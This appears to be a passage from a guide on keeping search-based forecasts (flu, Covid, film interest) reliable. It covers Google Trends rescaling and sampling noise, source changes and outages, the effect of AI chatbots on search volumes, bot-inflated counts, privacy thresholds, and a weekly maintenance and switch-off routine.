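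An operator can prepare for the loss of a data source by repeating the held-out test with each source removed in turn, and by keeping a working version of the model that doesn't need the source most at risk.

### Why one search gives different numbers

The Google Trends website sets the highest value in each download to 100 and scales the rest to match. A new peak therefore changes every earlier figure. In this invented example, a surge arrives in week 5:

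| Week | Searches per million | Downloaded after week 4 | Downloaded after week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| 5 | 200 | – | 100 |

An operator who added the latest figure to the old file would get 40, 60, 80, 100, 100 and would miss the surge. The operator can correct this by using the weeks that appear in both downloads. Weeks 1 to 4 add up to 280 in the first download and 70 in the second, so multiplying the second by four puts week 5 at 400. Rounding is harder to undo. For example, a week with 0.8 searches per million would appear as 2 in the first download and 0 in the second. *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series* (2020) proposes a way to calibrate these scaled and rounded figures.

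Google also calculates the figures from a sample of searches, and the sample changes. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, downloaded the same ten years of searches for "GDP Growth" several times. The correlation between any two downloads was only 0.50 to 0.56 for Brazil and 0.52 to 0.66 for the United States. It rose to 0.92 for Brazil and 0.95 for the United States when they compared the average of seven downloads with the average of seven others.

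A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many downloads a forecaster needs. If single downloads have a correlation of *r* and their errors are independent, averages of *n* downloads should have a correlation of

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.55 and seven downloads, this gives 0.90, close to what the researchers found. Very popular terms vary much less and may not need averaging.

Medeiros and Pires then used pandemic-related searches to nowcast severe respiratory illness in Brazil in 2020. The typical error ranged from 901 to 1,341 cases a day with single downloads, and fell to 889 with the average of eight. For deaths, averaging beat the typical single download by 6%, although the best single download did slightly better than the average. The test had no baseline of past cases, so it can't show how much the searches themselves helped.

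Google stores each result for 24 hours, so repeating a request on the same day returns the same sample. Collecting seven samples this way would take a week, which is too long for a nowcast. *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends* (2020) avoids the wait by requesting different periods that all include the date of interest. The forecaster has to put the samples on a common scale before averaging them.

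For rare search terms, combining several in one request works better than adding up separate downloads. In Google data for Tennessee, Djorno and colleagues got zeros in 96% of weeks for "cold virus", 63% for "high fever" and 86% for "symptoms of pneumonia". Adding up the three downloads left zeros in 60% of weeks. Asking Google for searches containing any of the three phrases lowered that to 40%, because the combined volume passed Google's privacy threshold more often.

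### Detecting a change at the source

Averaging doesn't help when Google changes its method. In July 2022 it began using a larger sample for Google Health Trends, a restricted service for researchers, and replaced all figures from 1 January that year. *Infodemiologists Beware* (Myburgh, 2022) compared the new figures with data downloaded a few weeks before the change, covering 421 topics in 30 countries. The old and new figures for 2019 to 2021 had a typical correlation of about 0.96. For the first months of 2022 it was 0.26, and the new figures were mostly higher. In a model that combined old and new downloads, the change could have looked like a rise in public interest.

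Forecasters can check for changes in the data by downloading a stretch of old data again each time and comparing it with the saved copy. They can also count the zeros. In the flu data that Djorno and colleagues used, the share of zeros rose from 64% to 84% between downloads made two weeks apart in February 2024. Using the raw data would have raised the squared error of their national forecasts by 54%.

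A fault can also affect only new figures. From 13 May to 6 August 2024, an outage at Google cut all its symptom-search figures by 25% to 50%. A forecaster could easily mistake the resulting fall in cough or fever searches for a summer with little illness. Delphi also publishes a control series of searches about conditions unrelated to Covid, including type 2 diabetes and hair loss. If these fall along with searches for cough, a fault at the source is the more likely cause. The operator should then stop using the signal, since the true figures for those weeks are lost.

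### AI answers and chatbots

People can now ask a chatbot about a fever, or read an AI-written answer above Google's search results. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked the desktop browsing of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. When households started using ChatGPT regularly, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for a few weeks. By weeks 20 to 30, their searches had fallen by about 39% of their earlier average, relative to households that started later. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the fall, because a new job or project could have led households both to try ChatGPT and to change how much they searched.

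The researchers also studied what happened after OpenAI gave people without an account access to ChatGPT's web search on 5 February 2025, a date that users didn't choose. Among households already using ChatGPT without an account, conventional searches didn't change detectably overall, but they fell by 36% in the households that had searched least before.

A general fall in searching need not harm a forecast, because Google Trends reports a topic's share of all searches. Suppose people make a million searches and 5,000 of them, or 0.5%, are about flu symptoms. If every kind of search falls by 20%, the share is still 0.5%. If symptom searches fall by 40% and the rest by 20%, the share drops to 0.38%, and a model would estimate about a quarter less flu even if the same number of people were ill.

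The important question is whether symptom searches are moving to chatbots faster than other searches. Shi and colleagues couldn't tell, because they couldn't see what people typed. Surveys suggest that many people ask chatbots about health, though they may still search as well. Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* reports that the share of US adults who asked chatbots about health doubled from 16% in 2024 to 32% in 2025. PBS's *why so americans are using ai for health guidance* (2026) puts the share at about a quarter for the previous 30 days.

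The most direct evidence comes from Xu, Du and Gardner (2026), *Rising LLM Use Undermines Search-Based Indicators of Respiratory Hospitalizations*. They found that Google symptom searches became less useful for predicting hospital admissions as language model use rose across US states. Their abstract doesn't give the size of the decline. Google's data also deteriorated in 2024, which could produce a similar pattern, so the link to language models is plausible but weakly supported.

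AI answers on Google's pages have a different effect, since Google still records the search but the person may skip whatever they would have done next. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) studied 900 Americans and found that they clicked less, and more often stopped browsing, when an AI answer appeared. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites an estimate that these answers cut Wikipedia page views by about 15%. The effect is probably larger where an answer appears, because *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) averages over many searches that had none. A film forecast that uses Wikipedia views and was fitted before 2024 would therefore tend to be too low.

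UCLA Anderson Review reports that AI answers appeared for 57.9% of questions but only about 9.5% of single-word searches, and that queries of six to nine words were growing fastest. "How long does covid last?", the best single search in the study of US counties, is therefore more likely to bring up an AI answer than "fever".

There seems to be no comparable measurement for film searches. Someone looking for a trailer wants to watch a video, which a written answer can't replace, so those searches may hold up better than questions about symptoms.

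An operator can check for all these changes by tracking the ratio of searches to the outcome. If a search index on the same scale was 60 last winter and 45 this winter in weeks with 1,000 hospital admissions, people are probably searching differently. Refitting the model corrects a gradual change like this. If the ratio varies widely from week to week, the signal has lost information that refitting can't restore.

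### Bots, promotion and generated posts

Fake interest is cheap to produce. *New Moon*'s 1,366 tweets an hour come to about 229,000 a week. X charges 1.5 cents to create a post through its API, so matching that total would cost about $3,400 in fees. A campaign would also need many accounts that X didn't block, but a language model can now word every post differently, so a simple search for duplicates wouldn't catch them.

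The best-documented case of a distorted popularity count is the music experiment with the reversed ranking, in which false popularity mostly became real. Such manipulation is hard to detect afterwards because the outcome moves towards the faked signal, which makes the forecast look accurate. Evidence from live forecasts is much weaker, since outsiders rarely know which accounts are fake.

Counting distinct accounts instead of posts limits how much one bot can raise the count by posting often. An operator can also examine a sample of posts whenever the count jumps. Reading 1,000 posts and their authors' profiles costs $15 at X's prices, and can show whether most of the accounts are new or post about nothing else. If so, the operator should drop the signal for that film or protest and rely on one that is harder to fake.

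Paid promotion may sell tickets as well as generate posts, so advertising spending belongs in the baseline.

### Missing people and exposed people

Google had 99% of the search market in India in June 2022, 87% in the United States, 76% in Japan and under 4% in China, according to figures in Myburgh's paper. About 37% of the world's people were not online. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies* (Cruvinel, Jorge and Lotto, 2026) warns that search data underrepresent people with limited internet access or little skill in using it. Those people may be the most at risk of disease. Refitting can correct the average level for a country, but it can't reveal an outbreak confined to people who don't search. The operator needs to score the forecast separately by region, and by age where the official figures allow it, then withhold it where it fails.

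Privacy rules remove other places from search data. *Identifying the geographic leading edge of Lyme disease in the United States* took 30 daily samples of searches in 206 US media markets. For 2004 to 2021, no sample gave a figure for "Lyme disease" in four markets or for "tick bite" in 30. Where many samples were missing, the remaining values varied greatly and were sometimes far too high, probably because only samples with unusually many searches passed the privacy threshold. Averaging only the values that appear would then exaggerate interest in the smallest places, so a forecaster should set a limit on missing samples and drop any market that exceeds it.

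The thresholds exist because small counts can identify people. If a village has one search for a rare disease in a week, neighbours who know that someone there is ill may guess who made it. Larger totals can also reveal that search. If the county has 41 such searches with the village included and 40 without it, subtraction gives the village's count. Google therefore adds random noise to its symptom data as well as withholding small counts. Operators who hold posts or logs should also protect people's identities, by publishing only totals for large groups and deleting names and account details after counting.

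### A maintenance routine

A weekly routine can catch most of these faults:

1. Save the raw download with its date, region, period, search terms and filters.
2. Compare old weeks with the previous download, count the zeros and look at the control searches.
3. Check that the software is still reading every language and source, to catch faults like the one EMBERS had with Portuguese dates.
4. Refit the model on a fixed number of recent weeks, such as the 104 that ARGO uses.
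5. Issue two forecasts, one with the signal and one without, and store both.
6. When the official figure arrives, record both errors.

Every few months, the operator should also look for new search terms and test them on weeks that played no part in choosing them.

Refitting alone reacts too slowly to a sudden fault. Ten weeks after a change at the source, more than 90% of a 104-week window still comes from before it. The operator therefore needs a separate rule for switching the signal off, written before launch. One reasonable version has two parts:

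- Switch off at once if a data check fails, and return to the forecast without the signal.
- Switch off if the forecast with the signal has had a larger average error than the one without it over the last 26 weeks. Switch back on only after it has done better for 13 weeks in the background.

The period has to be long enough that a useful signal is unlikely to look harmful by chance. Suppose a signal reduces the error by 0.03 percentage points on average, but the weekly gain has a standard deviation of 0.10. The signal would look harmful about 20% of the time over eight weeks, and about 6% of the time over 26 weeks. The real risk is higher because errors tend to persist from week to week. Even 80 weeks may not be enough. Djorno and colleagues' 58% reduction in squared error at national level was statistically significant in one test (*p* = 0.044) but not in another (*p* = 0.37).

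A rule like this, with its 26-week comparison, would probably have retired Google Flu Trends before the winter of its worst overestimates. In 2011–12, it was already far less accurate than the CDC's last figure.

The rule depends on official figures, which can also stop. *What's the latest in respiratory virus trends?* (PopHIVE, 2025) reported at the end of October that the CDC had not updated its respiratory virus data since 26 September. During such a gap the baseline goes out of date, so a search signal may be more useful than usual, but nobody can tell whether it is still accurate. The operator should keep the last fitted model, widen the stated range each week, and compare the signal with another record, such as the electronic health records that PopHIVE used.
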